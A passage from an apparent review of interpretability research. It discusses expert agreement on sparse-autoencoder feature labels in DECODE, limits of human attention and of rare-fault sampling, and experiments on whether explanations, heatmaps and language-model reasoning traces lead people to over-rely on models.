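Features have no established set of correct labels, so Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had placed in a final category by hand. One of the researchers and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled these features independently. The researcher then consulted the model's reasons and chose the final labels. This took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature. The reference set is therefore one person's judgment, formed with a model's help, and Kim and colleagues say that it is not independent ground truth.

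They compared labels with the reference set using macro-F1. For each category,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of features correctly placed in the category, FP the number wrongly placed there, and FN the number that belong there but ended up elsewhere. Macro-F1 is the average over the five categories.

| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
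| One expert, hand-set and propagated labels together | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert, hand-set labels only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert, propagated labels only | 0.23–0.29 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

Two hours of an expert's time seem to have improved very little on the automatic scores, but the experts and the scores made different mistakes. Using the scores alone, the software recognised only 10% of the Noisy Activation features and labelled 58% of them Well-Explained. The experts' sessions, including propagated labels, identified 67% to 87% of them. The experts are the better choice for an analyst who wants to avoid relying on meaningless features, although they found far fewer of the incoherent splits (23% to 44%, against 77% for the scores).

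Small differences in macro-F1 mean little here, because rare categories count as much as common ones and the reference set has only 11 Missed Context features. Suppose a set of labels correctly identifies seven of those features, misses four and has four false alarms. Getting two of the seven wrong would lower macro-F1 by about 0.03, which is more than the 0.01 difference between P2 and the automatic scores.

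The propagated labels' low scores are unsurprising given how few examples the classifiers had for the rarer categories. P1 marked two features as Missed Context, and P1's classifier extended the label to 731. P2 marked three, and P2's classifier extended it to 243. For Missed Syntax, the final totals differ by a factor of 17.

Most of the gain in the three experts' combined score of 0.62 came from having more hand-set labels, rather than from pooling their opinions. Every feature in the reference set has a hand-set label from at least one expert, so combining all three removes the classifiers' guesses. Replacing these guesses changed 259 labels across the three sessions, for a net gain of 158 correct ones. Majority voting changed 21, for a net gain of nine. The combined score is also within the range that the experts reached separately on their own hand-set labels.

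We can therefore infer little from 0.62 about the other 16,151 features, where every label is a classifier's prediction. The classifiers may do better there, because the reference set over-represents features the software selected because they were difficult. Kim and colleagues argue that the labels are good enough to identify Noisy Activation as the main kind of failure, since all three experts reached that conclusion. This is plausible, but the experts all used the same examples, explanations and summary numbers, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

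As a remedy, P1 suggested showing a random sample of the propagated labels for checking. Checking a hundred would take one to two hours and give the classifier's accuracy, as judged by the expert who checks them, to within about ten percentage points.

### Do two people agree?

Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who put nearly everything in the same category will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

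κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two experts agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each expert uses each category. Suppose each expert calls half the features Well-Explained and half Noisy Activation. They would agree on 50% by chance, so if they agree on 75%, kappa is 0.5.

Kappa between pairs of DECODE experts ranged from 0.481 to 0.663. In the example with two equal categories, that would mean agreeing on 74% to 83% of features. Some experts were consistently stricter than others about what counted as Well-Explained rather than Noisy Activation. Kim and colleagues recommend a shared codebook of worked examples, which might reduce such differences. Reading order also mattered. P2 read the language models' suggestions before the examples and later reversed three labels, while P1 and P3 read the examples first and did not have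 this problem.

Any two experts hand-set final labels for only 16 to 25 of the same features, so an agreement figure computed from those would be very rough.

*From Input to Output* (2026) includes a similar comparison. Two annotators rated 40 features, in part by scoring how plausible an interpretation was on a five-point scale. Their scores were within one point of each other 92.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.841. They also labelled how the interpretation of what activates a feature relates to the interpretation of what it does to the output, choosing from Equivalent, Shift or Break. They agreed on this label for 70% of features, with a kappa of 0.576. The two kappas are not directly comparable, because the first gives partial credit for near misses. Still, the result resembles DECODE's, where the hardest judgement was also what kind of failure a feature showed.

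Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated the interpretability of features from 0 to 100, and randomly chosen features averaged 52.8. The researchers warn that their selection of annotators affected the results, and that a truly random group would probably vary more.

Two people can also write the same label for different features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyses human-written labels from the *Sparse Feature Circuits* project, which average about three words. Knowing a feature's label still leaves 2.85 bits of uncertainty about which feature it is, the same as choosing among about seven equally likely candidates. So even if readers agreed perfectly on a label like "plural nouns", that would not show they had noticed what distinguishes one such feature from another.

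Two readers may also agree and both be wrong. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the researchers rated 30 random features from each autoencoder. They noted that they might have settled too confidently on a single meaning for a feature that had several, or missed features too abstract to spot. The second error is relevant to DECODE, because a feature with a subtle pattern would look like Noisy Activation to someone who couldn't see the pattern.

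### How much a reader can hold in mind

Each stage of DECODE has one question, partly because Kim and colleagues believed that judging several interacting criteria at once would exceed working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind while using it. In experiments on visual working memory, people typically have to remember a few coloured shapes after the shapes disappear. Most estimates put the limit at three or four objects, according to *Capacity and selection in immersive visual working memory following naturalistic object disappearance*, although people may remember more when the objects are familiar or meaningful.

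*Limitations of concurrently representing objects within view and in visual working memory* describes broad agreement that people can represent only three or four objects at once, even when the objects remain visible. Keeping 20 activating examples on the screen therefore helps less than one might expect, though this limit doesn't prove that nobody can use them.

Psychologists disagree about how to interpret the limit on working memory. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments to compare a model with a limit of four units and one with a limit of seven. Oberauer (2022), in *Little Support for Discrete Item Limits in Visual Working Memory*, questioned whether the limit is a fixed number of items. Earlier experiments had suggested that people guess after recalling three or four items, as if they had stored nothing about the rest. He ran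 four experiments with 24 people each and did not reproduce that result. Some people appeared to guess, but they may have chosen to guess even though they still had a weak memory of the item.

None of these experiments used pages of text, so the numbers do not transfer directly. An expert can also treat several words as one unit, such as "legal boilerplate". The limit on comparing many things at once probably does transfer. A reader can get around it by forming a hypothesis from the first few examples and checking the others one at a time, keeping only the hypothesis and the current example in mind. The first guess then strongly influences what the reader notices. If three examples mention rivers, the reader may check the remaining 17 for water and never notice that they all contain a proper name.

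### Missing what is rare

Most faults that worry an auditor are rare, and people miss rare things more often than common ones. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) demonstrated this with breast cancer specialists in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening. With these included, about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but people also miss rare targets more often in laboratory experiments that vary only the frequency.

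*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. It separates a searcher's sensitivity (how well they can tell targets from non-targets) from their criterion (how much evidence they require before reporting a target). When targets were rare, the criterion became much stricter, while sensitivity did not reliably change. Small studies reported larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

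More readers do not always solve the problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed such cells, the students missed 51.1% of them, and majority voting made the miss rate worse. If each of three people independently has a probability p of recognising a cell, the majority recognises it with probability

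p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. With p at 0.40, the majority manages only 0.35. Sending a case for review when any one reader flags it avoids this trap, at the cost of more false alarms.

It is unclear how much of this applies to people reading features, partly because they never learn whether their judgments were right. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger shift when searchers got this feedback after each trial. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they became more willing to put things in a category as it became rarer, so a reader who finds few bad features might start rejecting slightly odd ones. The students in the blood-cell experiment also had no feedback during the main task, but they became cautious, perhaps because they knew in advance how rare the cells would be.

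Task difficulty probably matters too. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which even novices did not miss lesions more often when they were rare, possibly because the task was easy.

Screening research abstracts is closer to reading features, because both involve looking for a few relevant cases among many short texts. For the review *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, people on a crowdsourcing platform screened 10,198 records, of which 123 (about 1.2%) were eligible. They found 109 of the eligible records and missed 11%. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* reports research in which single screeners missed a median of 5% of relevant studies, with a range from 0 to 58%. These figures suggest that reading for rare items can go better than the worst visual searches, but that one reader's results are a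 poor guide to another's.

Fatigue may be less of a problem than people assume. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) examined how 360 specialists screened more than a million women, spending a median of 36 seconds on each case. Cancer detection did not fall as the specialists worked through up to 200 cases without a substantial break, and false alarms became less common. This suggests that a two-hour session like those in DECODE is not too long in itself, but the specialists chose their own pace and breaks, so the result does not justify compulsory long sessions.

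Tools can increase the share of faults among the items a person inspects. After propagation, Incoherent Splitting accounted for between 0.1% and 0.35% of features, about as rare as breast cancer in ordinary screening. But DECODE showed the experts only pairs that pointed in similar directions. Their hand-set totals imply that they marked at least 7 to 13 of the 59 to 79 pairs they inspected as incoherent, or roughly one in ten to one in five. If prevalence affects people inspecting features as it does radiologists, this kind of filtering should reduce misses among the pairs shown, but they won't see any faults the filter excludes.

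Epping and colleagues tested two other remedies with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Making cancerous cells more common in the practice images that gave feedback reduced misses but increased false alarms. The second remedy was to ask for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, then correct them using images with known diagnoses. Combining nine yes-or-no answers left 28% of the cancerous cells undetected. Combining nine corrected probabilities reduced that to about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

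Both remedies need cases with known answers, which features lack. A designer could create some by pairing one feature's examples with another feature's explanation, then check whether readers notice. This would measure how often readers miss a mismatched explanation, but not how often they miss subtler faults.

### What a sample can promise

Random sampling avoids reading everything, and the arithmetic is the same as for catching a rare feature in a sample of text. To be 95% confident that fewer than a fraction p of features are faulty, an inspector needs n checks with no failures among them, where

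n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For p = 1 in 1,000, this requires about 3,000 clean checks, or 33 to 46 hours of work at the DECODE experts' pace per label. For large sets, the number of checks hardly depends on the size of the set, so the same week of work would be enough for 262,144 features or 30 million.

Human checks have usually been much smaller. Kim and colleagues say that manual inspection typically covers around a hundred features. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a careful study in which raters judged 150 features from one model and 192 from another without knowing which autoencoder each came from. Those samples were large enough to compare the typical quality of two designs, but they would be weak evidence about rare faults. Even 150 checks without a failure only support the claim that failures are rarer than about 1 in 50.

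The calculation assumes a random sample, but the features that the DECODE experts labelled by hand weren't chosen at random. The software selected them because they were typical, ambiguous or disputed. This is a sensible way to choose examples for training a classifier, but the share of faults in the whole set can't be inferred from the share among those features.

It also assumes that the inspector recognises every fault. If readers miss 30% of faults, as the radiologists did in the clinic, about 4,300 clean checks are needed instead of 3,000. At the students' miss rate of 51%, about 6,100 are needed. If the fault doesn't show on the page, no sample is large enough.

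Wrongly rejecting sound features is just as much of a problem. A reader who does this one time in a hundred will report about 30 failures in 3,000 checks even if every feature is sound. Given how often the DECODE experts disagreed, 3,000 checks with no failures seems very unlikely without second opinions on the rejected features. Even one confirmed failure raises the number of checks needed to about 4,700.

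For the autoencoder that Kim and colleagues examined, sampling cannot guarantee a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, since the experts' labels put nearly half the features in Noisy Activation. Sampling is much better suited to measuring failures that common, and a few hundred random checks would be enough. When failures are rarer, a clean sample can still leave many of them unfound. In a set of 262,144 features, a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 could still leave about 260 faulty features, and the sample would not show which ones they are.

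## Do people trust visual explanations more than they should?

Most people who see an explanation have to decide whether to act on a single answer from a model, shown with a heatmap or a few sentences. For example, a doctor may be looking at an X-ray and a suggested diagnosis. An explanation that makes a wrong diagnosis look right leaves the doctor worse off than no explanation at all.

### Trust, reliance and how to measure them

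Trusting a system is different from relying on it, which means acting on its output. *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren, 2024) adopts a definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in an uncertain situation where the person has something to lose. A tired doctor may doubt a model and still accept its diagnosis because checking would take ten minutes, while another may think highly of the model but overrule it. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. They measure reliance by giving people cases with known answers and counting how often people go along with the model.

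People can rely on a model too much or too little. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define over-reliance as the share of a model's wrong answers that people accept. The matching rate for under-reliance is the share of right answers that people reject:

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

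under-reliance = right answers rejected / all right answers

Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions with a model that is right on 80 of them, and explanations change their behaviour like this:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Under-reliance | 5% | about 1% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 90% |
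| Correct decisions | 82 | 81 |

With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. In a hundred decisions without explanations, people keep 76 right answers and correct 6 wrong ones, so 82 decisions are correct. With explanations, they keep 79 and correct 2, so 81 are correct. People accept nearly every mistake when they see explanations, but because the total drops by only one, accuracy alone would suggest that the explanations hardly matter.

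The danger becomes visible when the model gets worse. If a is the model's accuracy, u is under-reliance and o is over-reliance, then for yes-or-no decisions

accuracy of the decisions = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the model is right on only 60% of the scanner's images. If people keep the same habits, they make 69 correct decisions out of 100 without explanations and 63 with explanations.

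A quick way to judge an explanation is to check whether it widens the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. An explanation that merely persuades raises both rates. In an invented example, people without explanations accept 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, a gap of 25 percentage points. With explanations, the gap shrinks to about 9 points.

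These rates mean little without a baseline. A person who ignores the model and tosses a coin will agree with about half of its wrong yes-or-no answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose a task with four possible answers partly because random guessing would then match a wrong answer only a quarter of the time. People may also make the same mistake as the model on their own. An experiment on explanations therefore needs a second group that sees the model's answers without explanations.

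### Does an explanation make decisions more accurate?

Many studies had seemed to show that explanations help, because people who saw a model's answers and explanations did better than people working alone. But in the studies that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the model alone was more accurate than people working with or without its help. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the model is more accurate than the people it helps, they improve by agreeing with it more often, whether or not they understand the explanations.

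Bansal and colleagues therefore used a model about as accurate as the people it assisted. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Some judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions, close to what unaided people had scored in pilot tests. Every assisted group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short written argument for the law questions. A bonus for exceeding 90% on the reviews gave people a reason not to agree with the model every time.

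On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own. When they saw the model's answers and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, more often than the model alone. Adding highlights for the model's answer gave 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the other two tasks, people with the model's help again did better than either people or the model alone, and explanations added no significant improvement. Even explanations written by a person, which the researchers intended as an upper limit on quality, did not help.

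The average combines two opposite effects. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the model was right. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the law questions but raised it by 5% on the book reviews. The researchers suggest that people could easily spot most of the model's mistakes on the book reviews, so they may have learned to rely on it less. If so, the harm from a persuasive explanation depends partly on whether the reader could have caught the mistake unaided.

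The workers' opinions did not match their decisions. For the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the human-written explanations called the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only answers and confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for the book reviews, and 63% and 45% for the law questions. A designer who tested these explanations only with a questionnaire would have judged them a success.

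### Can people see from a heatmap that the model is wrong?

Those experiments used highlighted text. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of image classifiers in 19 online studies with 50 people each. Most of the studies used photographs of birds, because few people know bird species well enough to do without the explanation. The researchers also left out the species names.

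The study compared four explanation methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet both produce heatmaps, but BagNet is itself a classifier. It adds up evidence from small regions of the image, and its heatmap shows the values it added. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to patches from training photographs, and ProtoTree arranges the comparisons in a decision tree. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct.

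| Method, bird photographs | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

A convincing explanation is only weak evidence that a prediction is right. Given the rates in the table, if a bird classifier is right 80% of the time, a convincing Grad-CAM heatmap raises the chance that its prediction is right to 81%. A convincing ProtoPNet explanation raises it to about 85%.

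The researchers call this confirmation bias, meaning that people who see an explanation lean towards believing the prediction. But the study had no group without explanations, because a prediction with neither a name nor an explanation would have given people nothing to judge. The results show that people were bad at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but not that heatmaps made them more trusting. They might have said yes about two-thirds of the time whatever they saw. The participants also knew little about machine learning, and an ornithologist who could see the species names would presumably do better.

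Another task showed people four predictions at once, each with its own explanation, which reduced the tendency to say yes. People had to pick the correct prediction, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model's choice was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. The researchers also asked which of the four the model had chosen. When the model was wrong, people answered this question correctly 53.6% of the time.

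So people could often tell from the heatmaps what the model had decided, but they could almost never tell when it was wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) distinguishes simulatability, which is whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do, from verifiability, which is whether it helps them judge if a given answer is correct. A doctor with a patient needs verifiability, while simulatability may be enough for a developer studying a model.

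Participants nevertheless valued the explanations highly. In low-risk uses, they would on average give up a model with explanations only if the alternative was 6.2% more accurate; in high-risk uses, it had to be 10.9% more accurate. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and lowered this to 3.5 when they saw their scores.

### Flaws that nobody has mentioned

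Developers also use heatmaps to decide whether a whole model is fit for use. A model that detects hip fractures may rely on the type of scanner, for example, and its developer would want to know this before a hospital installs it. Adebayo, who also led the earlier randomisation tests of heatmaps, examined this use with Muelly and other colleagues in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They built models with known flaws. In one case, they pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so the model learned to use the tag instead of the bones. They counted a model as flawed only if adding such a cue to other images changed more than 85% of its predictions to the class associated with that cue.

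They first compared the heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the tag. When the tag was in the X-ray, the flawed model's heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. Heatmaps from a sound model, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an analyst could easily conclude from one of them that the sound model relied on the tag. When the tag was absent, the heatmaps did not reliably reveal the flaw. None of the methods reliably showed when a model had learned to use a blurred background, which is harder to see than a tag.

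The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group saw only predictions, and the others also saw one of three explanations:

- SmoothGrad, a gradient heatmap averaged over noisy copies of the image
- influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a prediction
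- TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes

The researchers warned some participants about possible misleading cues and told the others nothing. These are the median ratings for the flawed model:

| What people saw | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |
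| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only TCAV brought the typical rating below the middle of the scale, and only with a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people cannot depend on these methods to find a flaw they don't already suspect.

The ratings favor explanations slightly more than that conclusion suggests. Without a warning, people who saw any explanation rated the flawed model 3, a point lower than people who saw only predictions. Those who saw influence functions also gave a sound model a 3, so they may simply have become more cautious. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the sound model a 4, so these explanations seem to have given them some information, though too little to make them reject the flawed model. TCAV's better result also depends on someone thinking of "stripes" before the software can test for it.

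### Professionals and language models

Even specialists may trust visual explanations too much. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Kaur and colleagues, examined how data scientists used two popular tools. One fits a generalised additive model, which draws a separate curve for each input to show how it affects the prediction. The other, SHAP, divides a single prediction into contributions from each input. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about problems they met at work, watched 11 look for such problems with the tools, and surveyed 197 more. According to a summary in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), data scientists often misused the tools and trusted the results too much.

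That is discouraging, because checking models is part of a data scientist's job and these plots are much simpler than an attribution graph. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* also cites research in which users of clinical decision-support software tended to favour the model's recommendation over their own expertise, so expertise alone evidently doesn't prevent over-reliance. However, misreading a plot is different from accepting a wrong answer, so the findings on data scientists don't show whether professionals over-rely more or less than crowd workers.

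A language model's explanation is usually more text. The model may write out steps before its answer (a reasoning trace) or justify the answer afterwards. Neither has to match the computation that produced the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which separate groups saw different types of explanation and could not check the answers. Reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations both made people more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

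*Justified or Just Convincing?* cites three studies from 2021 to 2025, including the one by Bansal and colleagues, that also found that explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right. The result has therefore held for highlighted words from small classifiers and for fluent paragraphs from language models. However, the 2026 experiment deliberately created conditions in which over-reliance is likely. By contrast, a programmer who can run a model's code does not have to judge it by the explanation alone.

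Visual tools have the same problem when they contain such text. For instance, language models write the feature labels in ConceptViz and the explanations in DECODE, and a confidently worded phrase beside a set of examples may persuade a reader in the same way.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is often a choice about effort. Someone who receives an answer can accept it at no cost, or spend effort on checking it. As a rough rule, checking is worthwhile if

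(chance that the answer is wrong) × (value of correcting it) > effort of checking

On this view, explanations have often failed to reduce over-reliance because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task. A person who has to read a whole passage to check an argument about it might as well answer the question directly. An explanation should reduce over-reliance if checking it is much easier than doing the task.

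To test this, they asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, a highlighted path showed the route to that exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The mazes were grids of 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in the small and medium mazes. In the large mazes, it reduced over-reliance and, in an additional analysis, increased accuracy. Checking whether the path crosses a wall is far easier than solving a large maze, but it saves little effort in a small one.

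Next, the researchers replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, left, up, right"). People given the directions over-relied more than people shown the highlighted path, and no less than people given no explanation. The directions contained the same information as the path, but people had to trace them through the maze themselves.

Over-reliance fell to zero when the display made the mistake obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each, so the result rests on about 45 decisions. If those decisions were independent, a true over-reliance rate of up to about 6% would still be consistent with observing none.

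Higher pay also reduced over-reliance among another 114 people, who earned 1 cent per correct maze in some parts of the session and 50 cents in others. This fits the rough rule, because if one suggestion in five is wrong, checking can earn at most 0.2 cents per maze on average at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one.

These experiments show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but answers to mazes are unusually easy to check. If a path reaches an exit without crossing a wall, that exit is right, regardless of how the system found it. The explanation does not need to be faithful to the system's computation, because the reader can check the answer directly. A heatmap does not allow this kind of check. Even a perfectly faithful one may only show that the model's output depended on the left lung, and the doctor still has to decide what is wrong with the lung.

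Some explanations of real models are closer to the maze. If a model answers a question about a contract and highlights the clause it used, a lawyer can check the answer against the clause in a few seconds. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely help a person and an AI system together do better than either alone, because they don't support this kind of check. Most pictures of a network's internals have no obvious quick check.

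### What designers have tried

Part of the problem may be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion one sees. This may be why the DECODE expert who read the suggestions first had to reverse three labels. A forcing function interrupts this tendency by making people think before they see the explanation. The software can impose a delay or withhold the explanation until people have recorded their own answer.

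Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which forcing functions reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* similarly concludes that forcing functions reduce over-reliance without making reliance more appropriate. They also slow people down.

Even so, a remedy that leaves the accuracy of people's decisions unchanged can be useful. In the invented example of 100 decisions, a forcing function might lower the number of right answers people accept from 79 to 73 and the number of wrong ones from 18 to 12. They would still make 81 correct decisions, but over-reliance would fall from 90% to 60%. If the new scanner then reduced the model's accuracy to 60%, they would make about 71 correct decisions instead of 63. This benefit would not appear in an experiment where the model's accuracy is fixed.

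Showing the model's uncertainty is simpler, and it directs people's attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the model made eight mistakes on each set of 50 reviews. Seven were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident, an error rate of 28%, compared with 4% for the other 25. Someone who carefully checked only the less confident half would come across nearly all the mistakes.

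It is unclear how much of the improvement on the beer reviews came from the confidence scores, because no group saw the model's answers without them. Neural networks' confidence scores are often too high, so the researchers had to correct them using reviews with known answers, so that answers scored at 90% would be right about 90% of the time. Even then, people may miss the mistakes that get high scores, because a high score gives them a reason not to check.

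Another approach is to also show evidence against the model's answer. Bansal and colleagues tested this with book reviews. When the model labelled a review positive, for example, the software could also highlight the most negative sentence in a different colour. One version showed such evidence for every review, and an adaptive version showed it only when the model's confidence was low. In those low-confidence cases, people who saw the adaptive version agreed with the model less often, as the researchers had hoped.

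Neither version made the final decisions significantly more accurate than confidence scores alone did. A reader who doubts the model still has to find the right answer, and two highlighted sentences that support opposite answers may not help much. Fewer participants found the two-sided explanations useful, so users may be reluctant to adopt them.

Training is meant to teach people in advance where a model fails. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, grouped the examples in two datasets by existing labels and found groups that were large and difficult for a language model, so there were failure patterns to teach. In a user study, teaching helped people anticipate when the model was likely to fail, but there was no such benefit for the combined accuracy of people and model.

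One possible reason is that knowing a model is bad at arithmetic does not improve a person's own arithmetic. The training could still be useful if the person can pass the question to a calculator or a colleague, which an accuracy test may not allow. Someone must first find the model's weaknesses, and presumably look for them again whenever the model changes.

### What visualisation research has tested

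Chatzimparmpas and colleagues surveyed 542 visualisation techniques meant to increase trust in machine learning, up to September 2023. A 2020 survey by an overlapping team had covered 200. The newer survey sorts the reasons for trust into five levels, from the source of the data to the expectations of the user.

About 36% of the 542 techniques had no evaluation with users, compared with 51% in 2020. Some of these had probably undergone tests that need no users, such as measuring the distortion in a projection. Only 27 techniques, or 5%, had a comparative evaluation. The survey attributes this to the lack of a suitable counterpart for each new technique. But a study of reliance can always compare the new display with the model's answers and confidence scores alone. Bansal and colleagues made this comparison and found that explanations did not improve decisions.

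User bias is even less explored. Twenty-four techniques address it, compared with 413 for checking metrics and results, and the authors write that almost no visual analytics systems consider it. Researchers have thus worked much more on showing whether a model performs well than on finding out whether the display misleads the viewer.

Part of the difficulty is the stated aim of increasing trust. A tool that makes people trust every model more meets that aim, but it also worsens over-reliance on bad models. To find out whether trust is justified, researchers have to show people a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones and count how many of each they accept.

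*XALIGN* (2026) describes a tool that shows which inputs drive a prediction, partly to prevent over-trust. Three people tried it, and all agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much. One agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction, and the other two were unsure. These answers are useful feedback on the design, but they are opinions about how people would behave. Participants in the HIVE study thought they understood the explanations better before they saw their scores than afterwards.

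Human studies are expensive, and Chatzimparmpas and colleagues suggest replacing some of them with simulations. One proposed benchmark estimates how much a display could improve a perfectly rational reader's decision. It could identify displays that contain nothing useful, but it could not measure over-reliance, because such a reader would give a persuasive explanation only the weight it deserved.

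## Does looking inside a model lead to better models or better audits?

Even a visual tool that people over-trust could be worth using if it helps developers build better models or helps auditors find faults they would otherwise miss. In a well-known early success, Zeiler and Fergus traced an image classifier's activations back to pixels and used this method to win the 2013 ImageNet Challenge, as Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners*. A winning entry involves many design decisions, so the win doesn't show how much the visualizations contributed.

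### What developers did with what they saw

Subramonyam and Hullman looked for such outcomes in 52 papers on visualisation for machine learning, chosen from 414 published between 2010 and 2022. Each paper had to present an interactive visualisation, explain how a person could use it to change a model or its data, and include some kind of evaluation. They noted whether anyone had acted on each insight in a paper.

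| What the paper described | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one action by an expert user | 15 |
| Actions by the paper's own authors only | 12 |
| Possible actions that nobody took | 15 |
| No action | 10 |

About half the papers described a real action, such as correcting training labels, removing a layer or changing the learning rate. Nineteen also reported how the action affected the model, usually as a change in accuracy or error. The other 33 contain no concrete evidence that the tool improved anything. These papers should have been among the most likely to have such evidence, because the selection required a way to use what the display showed to change the model.

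CNNVis, a visualisation tool for image networks, provides one of the better examples of a model improving after inspection. After using it, an expert added batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and the network's error fell by 9%. But batch normalisation is a common technique, and the expert might have tried it anyway. To find out, someone would have to give a similar expert the same network and the same amount of time without CNNVis.

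Another problem is that designers choose which examples to publish and rarely report how many they tried. If an analyst makes 20 useless changes to a model, and each independently has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Subramonyam and Hullman describe a successful example as an existence proof, which shows that a tool can help once but not that it helps on average.

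The people and data were also unrepresentative. Formative studies, in which designers find out what users need, had between 2 and 20 participants, and in three papers the authors served as the experts. Several teams later asked the same experts to evaluate the finished tool. Nine papers used ImageNet, seven used CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs) and six used MNIST (handwritten digits). Researchers know these collections so well that a display can look successful by revealing a pattern they already expected. The CNNVis paper notes that MNIST was too simple to teach its designers much about diagnosing a network. Many systems also had stated limits, ranging from 20 to 1,000 classes or from 40 to 100 concepts.

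All 52 papers included a case study, and 34 also collected users' opinions. Only eight measured how well people performed with the tool. ConceptViz likewise collected opinions, with 12 students rating it favourably.

The survey has its own weaknesses. The two researchers coded five papers together and then divided up the rest, so most of the counts come from papers that only one of them coded. A tool may also have been useful even if the survey recorded no action for its paper, because users may have acted after publication.

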